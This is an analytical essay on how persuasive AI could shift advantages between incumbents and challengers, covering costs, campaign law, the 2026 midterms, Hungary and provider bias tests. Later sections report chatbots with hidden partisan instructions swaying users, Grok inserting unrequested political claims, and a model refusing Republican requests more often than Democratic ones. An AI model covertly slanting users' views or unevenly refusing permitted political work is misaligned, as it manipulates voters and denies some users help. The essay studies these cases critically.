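The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people did. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the AI. The researchers expected a lasting effect of five percentage points, so they divided $3.68 by 0.05 to get $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, lowered it to $48. For persuading voters with advertisements instead, they assumed a price of $50 per thousand viewings and an effect of 0.05 percentage points, which gives $100 per persuaded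 voter.

Nearly all the money therefore went toward getting people to talk. A model that cost ten times as much to run would raise the principal's cost per conversation by only about 12%.

These figures are for people persuaded on a policy, such as college tuition for undocumented immigrants. If each conversation still cost $3.68 but had the example's two-point effect on votes, each vote would cost $184. At that price, the principal could make up for the incumbent's better model with 10,000 extra conversations, for about $37,000. Making up for her own smaller reach would take 24,000 conversations and about $88,000.

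She might not be able to buy that many at any price. If every voter in the district saw the team's paid offer on Meta and responded at the same rate as in the test, it would produce about 2,700 conversations, well short of the 30,000 needed for 10% reach. To get more, a campaign needs a good contact list, volunteers or some other channel that people already pay attention to.

### When rivals respond to each other

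So far, each campaign's effort has been fixed. In practice, candidates decide how hard to compete partly by looking at their rivals. Economists often describe such contests with a formula like this one:

p = a·x / (a·x + y)

Here p is the incumbent's chance of winning, x is the incumbent's effort, y is the challenger's effort, and a is the incumbent's edge in technology. When neither side has an edge, a is 1 and equal effort gives each a 50% chance. If effort is measured in conversations, a is 2.0/1.5, or about 1.33, for the models in the example. With equal effort, the incumbent's chance then rises to 57%, and the challenger needs a third more conversations than the incumbent to restore even odds.

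If effort is measured in money, *a* has to include how many conversations each dollar buys. An incumbent whose contact list produces five times as many conversations per dollar has *a* = 5, even if both sides use the same model. If both sides spend the same amount, she has an 83% chance of winning.

Those odds are too extreme for most general elections. The formula suits a primary better because it leaves out party loyalty. It also depends only on the ratio between the two sides, so winning over four voters to the rival's three counts the same as winning over 600 to the rival's 450.

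The formula is more useful for showing how an edge affects the decision to compete. If winning is worth V to each candidate, and each spends whatever maximises their expected gain after costs, both spend V·a/(1 + a)² and the incumbent wins with probability a/(1 + a). If a is 1, each spends a quarter of V. If a is 3, each spends three-sixteenths, because extra spending improves the challenger's chances only a little and the incumbent doesn't need to spend as much. A large, visible edge could therefore protect an incumbent by discouraging challengers and their donors before the campaign begins. A legal limit on x and y would leave the edge, a, unchanged.

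### When those in power can reshape opinion

Persuasion can also have effects beyond a single election, because the next government inherits the public opinion that the last one left behind. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this with a governing "elite" that can pay to change how many people support a policy.

The model starts with one elite that always governs. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite wants, such as raising a tax or cutting it. It needs the support of at least half the public, and large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. If 90% of people favour raising the tax and the elite later wants to cut it, it has to change the minds of 40% of the public. If opinion is evenly split, it has to change almost no one's mind.

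An even split therefore works like insurance. The elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50%, and never away from it. Cheaper persuasion makes it move faster. (Kunievsky calls this polarisation, but he means only an even division of opinion, not hostility between the two sides.)

Kunievsky then adds a second elite, which always wants the opposite policy, and has the two take turns in power. An even split in public opinion is now risky for the ruling elite, because its rival can tip it just as cheaply as it can. The ruling elite may prefer to push opinion so far to one side that the rival won't pay to bring it back. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock".

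Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to each elite, and that shifting a share d of the public costs 25d². Moving 20% of people costs exactly 1, so neither elite would pay to move more. If today's ruler leaves support for its policy at 70%, the rival won't pay to bring it down to 50%, and the policy is locked in. If there is an even chance that the ruler will want the same policy next period, and it values that period at 90% of this one, the lock is worth 0.45 to the ruler, which will pay up to that much to create it.

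The next table shows what happens when the cost of persuasion falls to a quarter, first for both elites and then only for the one in power.

| Who has cheap persuasion | Support needed for a semi-lock | Cost of reaching it from 60% | Cost of reaching it from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Both | 90% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Only the ruler | 70% | 0.06 | 0.25 |

When neither elite has cheap persuasion, a ruler that starts with 60% support will pay to raise it to a level the rival can't afford to reverse. When both have it, the ruler won't, because the rival could afford to reverse any level below 90%. Kunievsky finds the same tendency in his simulations of longer contests. When persuasion is cheap enough for both sides, neither can entrench itself, and opinion settles at an even split.

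The last row departs from his model, which gives both elites the same costs. If only the ruler has cheap persuasion, the ruler will create a lock even when the public starts out evenly divided. On this reasoning, cheap persuasion makes policies easier to reverse when both sides have it and easier to entrench when access is unequal.

His other assumptions also limit what we can learn about incumbents from his model. The elites take turns governing on a fixed schedule, whatever the public thinks of them, so the model can show a policy becoming hard to reverse but not an officeholder becoming hard to remove. If public support decided who governed, a ruler would have a reason to build a comfortable majority instead of keeping people evenly divided.

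Kunievsky assumes that only the elite in power can persuade anyone, because it has much more influence over opinion than the opposition does. That assumption fits a government that controls television better than a House race, where the challenger can rent a chatbot too. If the opposition could argue back while out of power, a lock would be harder to maintain.

Opinion in the model also stays where the last ruler left it, but in experiments most of an AI's effect on opinion wears off within months. If opinion drifts back that quickly, a ruler would have to keep paying to hold support at 70%, and doing so might cost more than it was worth.

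## What incumbents hold and what challengers gain

The last example assumed that only the ruler had cheap persuasion. A real officeholder would need a source for that advantage, and the most likely ones come with the job: government records, taxpayer-funded staff, the party's voter lists and a network of donors. Anyone can rent a persuasive model, so the officeholder's advantage depends on how much more useful a model makes each of these assets.

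### Government records and public money

Governments know where people live, what they earn and which benefits they receive. These records would help a campaign choose whom to contact. For example, a tax office could list the current address of every household that gained from a new childcare credit, and a campaign with that list could send its AI to the people who had most reason to be grateful. A campaign that buys commercial data has to use age and neighbourhood to guess which households gained. Using government records to tailor the AI's wording would gain a campaign almost nothing, because personalisation added so little in the experiments.

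In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without written consent, with listed exceptions. House ethics rules stop a member's office from giving its constituent lists to the member's campaign. Both rules protect records, but AI could pass on much of what is useful in them without transferring the records themselves. Suppose the incumbent in the imaginary House race has her office use AI to answer 20,000 letters about housing costs, and the system finds which explanations satisfy people and which start arguments. Her staff could put those lessons into one page of instructions for the campaign's chatbot. Staff have always brought some of this knowledge to campaigns from memory, but an AI could learn more from the letters than any person could.

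A House member also gets roughly $2 million a year for staff, offices and official communication, while a challenger gets nothing. Campaigns struggle to get voters to start a conversation, but people who write to their representative have already done so. Suppose 9,000 constituents, or 3% of the district's voters, talked to the office's chatbot in the two months before an election. Buying that many conversations would cost about $33,000 at the $3.68 each that Chen and colleagues paid. With the two-point effect used earlier, they would be worth 180 votes. The true figure would probably be lower, because an official chatbot can't openly campaign.

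For a national government, even a tiny effect could add up. If 5 million people used an official chatbot and it made each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote for the governing party, the party would gain 5,000 votes. A campaign could not easily get that many people to talk to its own AI.

Public communication can also be openly political. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), the White House's digital team sets the tone for Republican campaigns with AI-generated posts that promote President Trump and attack his critics. The audience matters more here than the AI, since a challenger could make the same images in minutes but would reach far fewer people.

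### Party lists and donors

Democratic campaigns track voters in VAN, a database that holds contact details and notes from earlier canvassing. *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work* (Sifry, 2024) reports that in some states the Democratic Party gave only incumbents access to it. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party that often supports challengers to sitting Democrats, built its own system, Votivate, for that reason. Sifry mentions the restriction in passing while describing an AI product based on Votivate and doesn't name the states, so it is unclear how common the practice was.

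As persuasive AI makes conversations with voters cheaper, a list like this becomes more valuable, and a campaign without one is at a greater disadvantage. A campaign with enough volunteers for 2,000 calls can't use most of 40,000 working phone numbers, but one with an AI caller can use them all. An AI could also read ten years of canvassers' handwritten notes, which no volunteer has time for, and pick out the households most likely to be persuadable.

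A challenger without VAN can still get the public registration records that most states sell or give to candidates, and can buy phone numbers from data companies. But she can't buy the party's own history of contact with those voters. This matters most in a safe seat, where the primary is the only contest likely to be close and the party would be withholding its list from one of the candidates.

Parties can also put pressure on the firms that sell campaign tools. In 2019 the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which runs the party's House campaigns, said it would not hire consultants who worked against sitting Democratic members in primaries. It dropped the policy in 2021. A similar policy for AI vendors could hurt challengers more, because many of these vendors already serve only one side. Votivate's team told Sifry that they would let only progressive candidates use their tools,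 and the founders of Civox, which makes an AI caller, said they intended to work mainly with Democrats. If pressure from her party led its vendors to refuse a primary challenger, she couldn't simply turn to the other party's. She could still build a chatbot on a general-purpose model, if the provider allowed it, but she would need someone on her team who knew how.

An incumbent's donor list works in much the same way. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, uses AI to identify new small donors, a spokesperson told Axios. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did, so a campaign with a long list of past donors has a lot to gain from it. If AI persuaded an extra 2% of the people on a list to give $50, an incumbent with 10,000 names would raise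 another $10,000, enough to pay for about 2,700 conversations with voters. The same increase would bring in $500 for the school principal, who has 500 names.

This advantage is easier to overcome than the others. Individual donors favour incumbents much less than they did before 2010. A challenger who attracts national attention can build a long list in weeks, and AI would help her do that too.

### Where governing ends and campaigning begins

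Democracies have rules to stop officeholders from campaigning with public resources. Most of these rules date from a time when a person had to write and approve each message.

Imagine that a pensioner asks the chatbot on an official benefits website how to claim a winter heating payment. The chatbot explains the process correctly, then adds that the payment is higher this year because the minister fought hard for it. No official told it to add this, but the documents the department had given it to draw on included the ministry's press releases.

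In the United States, the most relevant rule is in Congress's annual spending laws, which forbid agencies to use appropriated money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, applies this ban to purely partisan material, material that glorifies an agency or its officials, and covert propaganda, which hides the government's role as its source. In 2015 the GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban by getting supporters to post a message about a water rule on their own social media accounts. People who saw the posts couldn't tell that the agency had written them.

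An American version of the heating chatbot might well pass. It speaks openly for the department, so it isn't covert, however persuasive it may be. One sentence of praise might count as glorifying an official, but the GAO gives agencies a lot of room to explain and defend their policies. A chatbot is also harder to audit than an advertisement because it writes a different answer for each person. To judge it, the GAO would need a large sample of conversations, and the department would have to have kept them.

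The Hatch Act of 1939 bars most employees of the federal executive branch from using their official authority to affect an election, and from engaging in political activity on duty. It would apply to an official who instructed a chatbot to praise the governing party before an election, but it is hard to apply to the heating chatbot, because no employee chose to say anything political. The act also doesn't cover the president, the vice-president or members of Congress, and the president decides whether to discipline senior appointees who break it. In 2019 the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the law, recommended that Trump remove his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he refused.

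Members of Congress may send official mail at public expense, but they may not send unsolicited mass mailings in the 60 days before an election in which they are candidates. A mass mailing is 500 or more largely identical pieces. The House applies similar limits to mass emails, texts and online advertisements.

This rule may restrain AI more than it ever restrained newsletters. Much of an AI's persuasive effect wears off within weeks, so a 60-day gap would remove much of the benefit of an official message before anyone voted.

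However, the rule exempts replies, so a member's office may answer people who write to it, right up to election day. That was harmless when each answer took a staff member several minutes. With AI, the office could hold a long conversation with everyone who got in touch, and each message would arguably count as a reply. If the office put a chat window on the member's official website, visitors would start the conversations themselves. The definition of a mass mailing doesn't do much to prevent this either, because the AI would write something different to each person.

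The United Kingdom relies more on convention. During the pre-election period, the weeks before a general election, ministers remain in office and public services continue. Under official guidance, however, civil servants are to avoid anything that could cast doubt on their impartiality or draw attention away from the campaign. Departments hold back new announcements and pause most advertising. Their websites stay online, but staff make few changes to them.

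A department can't freeze a chatbot the way it freezes a web page, because the chatbot composes new text each time someone asks a question. Switching it off would leave pensioners without help. It would be better to remove press releases and ministers' names from the documents it draws on, and to have officials test it with politically awkward questions before the pre-election period begins. The same precautions would make sense in the United States, and they would work whether or not anyone intended the chatbot to campaign. An officeholder who did intend it could ignore them, so it would also help to have an auditor outside the government read the conversations.

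### What cheap AI does for a challenger

AI can also help challengers more than incumbents. The incumbent in the House race already has speechwriters, a pollster and policy staff, so an AI that can do their work adds little to her campaign. The school principal has none of these people, and AI could replace most of a team she could never have afforded. Sifry describes one such tool, VotivateAI's Campaign Assistant, which writes a detailed strategy memo from a few facts about a race, such as how competitive it is and how much money the candidate has raised, and updates the memo as circumstances change.

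Mark Meckler, who runs the conservative group Convention of States Action, makes the most ambitious case for challengers in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*. He argues that a candidate who is good with AI can produce a professional commercial in a few hours, as good as one from a rival with $50 million. He says AI can then place it on social media, monitor the response and adjust the placements, replacing consultants who typically charge 15% to place advertisements. In March 2026 he predicted "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries".

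He is probably right about production costs. But most advertising money goes towards getting people to see the advertisement, and AI doesn't make airtime cheaper. If every candidate can produce a good commercial, the one who can afford to show theirs more often still has an advantage. Saving a 15% fee would let a challenger buy about 18% more advertising with the same budget, which is useful but won't close a gap of five to one.

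*AI and the Future of American Politics*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats. These challengers can use it to do campaign work and to get attention. The essay cites Jason Palmer, an unknown who used AI avatars in his campaign and beat President Biden in American Samoa's 2024 Democratic primary. It also cites Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania who in 2023 became the first to use an AI that could hold a conversation by phone. In Virginia, two challengers to Representative Don Beyer debated an AI version of him after he declined to take part.

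These examples are better evidence that AI attracts attention than that it wins elections. Fewer than a hundred people voted in the American Samoa contest, Daniels lost her primary, and Beyer kept his seat. The campaigns also drew attention because they were first. According to the essay, voters who had seen years of AI memes from the White House would be harder to impress in 2026.

Challengers may also benefit more from AI because they have less to lose. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells campaign technology to progressives, told Javaid that people can lead AI chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", and that this could end badly if the chatbot speaks in the candidate's voice. An incumbent with a ten-point lead has good reason to avoid that risk. But a challenger who is that far behind will lose unless something unusual happens, so a tool that might embarrass her but might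 also win over many voters could be a good bet. If so, challengers will probably adopt new uses of AI before incumbents do.

Ace Parsi, the West Virginia Democrat who used chatbots to text voters, fits this pattern. He was running in a strongly Republican state and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people didn't want. He told CBS News that using AI was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He went ahead because he wanted voters to feel heard, and chatbots could talk with many more of them than his staff and volunteers could. One candidate can't show that challengers generally adopt AI sooner, but Parsi's reasons are what we would expect if this argument is right.

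### When voters ask a chatbot

A challenger with little reach could gain most from voters who choose to ask a chatbot about candidates. About 25% of eligible voters have done so when deciding how to vote, according to Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship, quoted in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. A candidate doesn't have to buy these voters' attention, but does need the chatbot to give them accurate and preferably favourable information.

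Candidates for obscure offices can try to get into chatbots' answers at almost no cost. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a Denver-area transit district. Run for Something, a liberal group that encourages people to seek office and tracks chatbots' answers, found that chatbots seemed unable to handle questions about this race. For some obscure races, they told voters that the office didn't exist. The candidate got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, so that the site would list the race. His opponents benefited too, but a little-known candidate in an obscure race gains more from publicity than someone voters already know.

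In bigger races, candidates can pay for help influencing chatbots' answers. Reuters saw a strategy that the firm Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenging Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts. It proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could easily use, buying placements on websites they already cite, adding content on Reddit and YouTube, and then revising the material until the chatbots' answers reflected his platform. Fees for such work run from hundreds of dollars a month for simple monitoring to tens of thousands for consulting and media buying. Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters, so it isn't clear whether it adopted the plan, and nobody has shown how well such plans work.

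Incumbents have an advantage here as well. Chatbots draw on what other people have written about candidates, and an officeholder has years of news coverage, votes and official announcements. Tim Chambers, a consultant who spoke to Marketplace, advises candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia. This is much easier for members of Congress, because Wikipedia's guidelines presume that they merit an article but don't presume this for people who are only running for a seat. A long record can also hurt, since it gives chatbots more material for criticism. The principal can at least make sure that her own website answers the questions voters are likely to ask.

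### What the 2026 midterms showed

By 2026, using AI no longer set a campaign apart. Marketplace cites a survey from that summer in which 87% of campaigns and strategists used AI in their work. In another survey, the share of political consultants who used it every day rose from 34% to 57%.

Campaigns paid very little for the models themselves. Using campaign finance filings, the Washington Post counted 39 congressional candidates who had paid OpenAI. The largest political customer, the Republican National Committee, had paid about $9,700, enough to cover about 40 people for a year at $20 per user each month. The filings leave out a good deal of AI use, because consultants and texting firms pay for AI themselves and include it in their fees, and some staff use free accounts. Even so, they suggest that the price of a capable model was not what kept challengers from competing.

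Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter that Deck (2026) cites in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 at most in 2024. Better labelling and closer tracking may explain part of the increase.

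Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives an earlier, deliberately cautious count. By 4 September, its researchers had found 164 advertisements that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. Spending on them came to just under $80 million, an average of almost half a million dollars each. Meckler's challenger could have made any of these advertisements, but few challengers could have afforded to spend that much showing them.

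The advertisements are also a rough test of the fear that governing parties will use AI to stay in power. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and groups on their side produced 90% of the AI-generated advertisements in Poynter's count, but they lost both chambers. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertising. James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas even though he was one of the candidates whom opponents imitated most often in deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings).

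The defeat shows that heavy use of AI advertising can't rescue an unpopular party, but the advertisements may still have had an effect, because Republicans might have done even worse without them. *Voters were sick of incumbents* (Gioino, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which only 38% of voters approved of Trump's performance. An advantage worth a point or two would be hard to see in such a year. These were also mostly advertisements, not the conversations that changed people's minds in the experiments.

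Incumbents had an unusually bad year. According to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026), 37 House members and six senators lost in the general election, and 11 House members and two senators lost in primaries. The figures imply that voters re-elected about 90% of the House incumbents who reached the general election, down from 97% in 2024.

But Gioino's title is too strong. All 37 House members who lost in November belonged to the Republican caucus. Voters were rejecting the president's party, and Democratic incumbents were very safe. If AI had been helping challengers against incumbents of both parties, at least a few Democrats should have lost as well, though a strong national swing could have hidden a small benefit to their challengers.

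Primaries come closer to Meckler's prediction. NPR's *A tumultuous congressional primary season closes with record departures and defeats* (2026) calls the number of primary defeats a record. In the House, seven Democrats lost, nearly all of them to younger challengers. Four Republicans lost, and ABC News attributes most of those defeats to controversies or Trump-endorsed challengers, explanations that don't involve AI. The younger Democrats may have been more comfortable with AI than the people they beat, but nobody seems to have checked whether they used it more or had less money.

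As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether candidates who used AI won more often than similar candidates who didn't. Simply comparing winners and losers would be misleading, because candidates choose whether to use AI. The comparison would understate AI's effect if desperate challengers used it most, and overstate the effect if well-funded incumbents did. A useful study would compare candidates in similar districts with similar budgets, and distinguish campaigns that used AI to draft emails from those that used it to talk with thousands of voters.

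### Hungary

Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026 was a harder test of whether a challenger can win, because Levitsky and Way's description of an uneven playing field fits Hungary far better than it fits any American House race. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010. Its allies owned much of the press, public broadcasters favoured the government, and the state paid for billboard campaigns that repeated the party's themes. During the campaign, Fidesz and its supporters also circulated AI-generated videos attacking the opposition leader, Péter Magyar. Magyar's party, Tisza, won decisively, and Orbán conceded.

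Fidesz's defeat in 2026 shows that a governing party can control most of the media, spend public money on its message, use AI freely and still lose. These advantages may still have helped. Orbán had won the previous three elections with most of them, and by 2026 he also faced a weak economy and an opponent who had once belonged to his circle. Fidesz used AI mainly to make videos, so we can't infer from this election what would happen if a government had an AI that talked with millions of voters and the opposition had nothing comparable.

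Magyar's campaign suggests that a challenger in such a system most needs a way to reach voters directly. He toured small towns for months and built a huge following on Facebook, so he didn't have to rely on television stations that the government influenced. A better AI model would not have given him that audience. But he did depend on a private company that could have changed what its users saw.

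## How AI companies could tilt a contest

A campaign that rents its AI depends on the provider much as Magyar's campaign depended on Facebook. In the imaginary House race, the provider could sell both candidates the same model at the same price and still favour the incumbent. The model might argue better for her housing plan or refuse some of the school principal's requests. The provider's own chatbot might describe the incumbent more warmly to voters who asked about the race. A month before the election, the provider might suspend the principal's account for breaking a rule it had never enforced against the incumbent.

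A campaign would at least notice if an AI company suspended its access. Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener's newest tactic* describes a bot that Wiener's congressional campaign built on Anthropic's technology to mock his opponent Connie Chan's record as a San Francisco supervisor. If Anthropic had cut it off, Wiener could have complained publicly or moved to another provider. Wiener also wrote a California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported, so Chan could have asked whether the company would allow a similar bot attacking Wiener. Nothing suggests that Anthropic favoured either candidate. Still, a provider with an interest in the result will find it hard to prove that it applied its rules evenly.

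Uneven answers are harder to spot than a suspension, because each campaign sees only its own answers. A possible example appears in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a site run largely by AI systems. The site asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for Republican and Democratic versions of an email to a neighbour, ten times each. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. This was one request, and a volunteer could probably have reworded it. But a Republican volunteer who was refused would have had no way of knowing that Democrats rarely were.

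### What hidden bias does to opinions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, use a chatbot with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one task, participants asked it about little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. In another, they played a mayor dividing city money among four services, and discussed a first draft with the chatbot before making a final decision.

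People moved towards the chatbot's bias even when it contradicted their own party's views. The table shows how they changed their budgets, in percentage points of the total.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Only the last figure, for Republicans and veterans, is small enough to be due to chance. Participants who noticed the bias moved about as much as those who didn't, though people who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less.

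The neutral chatbot also moved opinion. On subjects that liberals usually support, it shifted both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version shifted them no further. A provider could therefore influence opinion without meaning to, even if it gives its model no partisan instructions.

The experiment is weak evidence about votes because the topics were obscure, the city was imaginary, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation. But the participants behaved much as voters might with an unfamiliar ballot. About 80% began by asking what the topic was, and in the budget task 48% asked for the chatbot's opinion, so the bias reached them in answers they had asked for.

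In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot had to find its own openings to bring up a basic income. It moved support for the policy by about 1 point (with a margin of error that includes zero), compared with 21 points for one open conversation. A lack of openings explains only part of the difference. Among people who heard the covert argument because they had the biased chatbot, the estimated effect was still about a fifth of the open conversation's. The median number of words about basic income per conversation was 54 in the covert version and 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as others, but it didn't persuade them more.

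Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that pushing harder would therefore hurt a company's business. That's plausible, but the participants were paid to use the chatbot and didn't send detectably fewer messages, so the experiment measured their intentions, not lost customers.

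A cruder attempt to sway users can fail within hours. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed immediately, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

Velez and colleagues may have underestimated what a determined provider could do. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, and kept those instructions restrained, whereas a provider could use post-training to make the model more persuasive. But they chose a policy about which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. A provider would gain little by slipping politics into unrelated conversations, and would have a better chance with voters who had already asked about the election.

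### When voters ask for advice

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 US conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. This small share is consistent with the estimate that a quarter of eligible voters have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote, because someone who asks about the ballot once may have hundreds of other conversations that year.

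The timing of these questions would suit a provider that wanted to influence the result. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the contest was low-profile, such as a judicial race or ballot measure. Voters know little about these contests, just as Fisher's participants knew little about covenant marriage, and an AI's influence on Election Day has no time to fade before people vote.

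Suppose a quarter of the 300,000 voters in the House district ask a chatbot about the race, and 40% of them use the same provider's. If slanted answers make each of them two percentage points more likely to vote for the incumbent, she gains 600 votes, as many as she would gain by using her own AI to talk to 10% of the district. If a tenth as many ask about the race, she gains 60. But the provider doesn't have to pay to reach voters, and it could slant answers in every district at once.

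Some chatbots recommend candidates openly. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) finds no clear election policy at xAI and cites a San Francisco Standard report that the company's chatbot, Grok, will readily endorse candidates. In November 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, complained that Grok had recommended Democrats for all three of Virginia's top state offices. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, so his politics were a poor guide to Grok's answers in this case. An owner's politics may be a better guide to how a company adjusts its chatbot over time, since SFist covered a report that Grok's answers had been moving to the right.

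A chatbot that avoids endorsements can still suggest a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Chris Johnson, an Atlanta voter who asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's May primary was the most libertarian. It declined to pick one until he told it to go by voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. The New Republic reports that Robert Siebelink, a California voter with 61 candidates for governor on his ballot, used Claude to narrow them down to two Democrats in half an hour. Both men chose their own criteria, but the chatbots selected the facts to apply them to, and neither man was likely to check all the candidates' records to see whether the selection was fair.

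Mistakes can have the same effect as deliberate bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes models that recommended voting for the communist party to left-wing voters in Japan, which their American providers presumably did not intend. A challenger who finds a chatbot giving voters bad information about her usually cannot tell whether anyone intended it.

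It's also hard to tell how much such answers matter. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's 2026 primary for governor and came third. According to Stocktonia, a case study named chatbots' unflattering answers about him as one factor. That may be right, but voters had many other reasons to choose someone else, and a case study can't separate the chatbots' effect from those reasons. If chatbots did hurt Steyer, then unfavourable answers can harm rich candidates as well as poor ones.

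### How companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic tests for political bias by giving a model pairs of requests that differ only in the side they favour, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs covering 150 topics. Another AI model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, helpfulness and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The grading model separately records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the opposing view.

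| Model | Date of score | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | 99% |

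The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot reports the October score but could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. The site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own, and graders from outside Anthropic judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as low as 82%.

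In the 2025 test, Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, which was probably less of a problem than it sounds. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But models that agree can still miss something. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked, which in a campaign amounts to a refusal.

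OpenAI's test looks for five kinds of political bias, which Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering the model's own political opinions, covering one side better than the other, and avoiding a political question without good reason. GPT-5 rates each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, its models stayed nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, repeats the company's commitment to neutrality and cites the test but gives no newer score.

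OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any political bias. The rate is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If about 5.75% were political, Anthropic's figure for Claude conversations in September, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.17%. This is still low, though it depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias.

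These tests would be much better at catching a chatbot that generally preferred one party than one with a narrow bias. Anthropic's test gives all 150 topics equal weight, so a model that was completely one-sided on one topic and perfectly fair on the other 149 would score 99.3%. A provider that wanted to influence only the debate about AI regulation could do so and still advertise an excellent score. The test also uses single answers to short requests, while persuasion usually takes place over a longer conversation.

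It also doesn't measure how persuasive the answers are. Two essays can have the same length and number of sources, yet one can change more minds. A better test would have the model argue each side to randomly chosen people and compare how far their opinions moved, as researchers did with Harris and Trump. Even then, a difference could come from the candidates or the voters rather than the model.

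Finally, the scores are for the chatbot that voters use, which runs with Anthropic's instructions to be even-handed. Businesses that build their own products on Claude must keep to the usage policy but don't have to follow that standard, which is sensible because a campaign's bot has to take sides. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the principal's bot will argue for her as well as the incumbent's bot argues for the incumbent.

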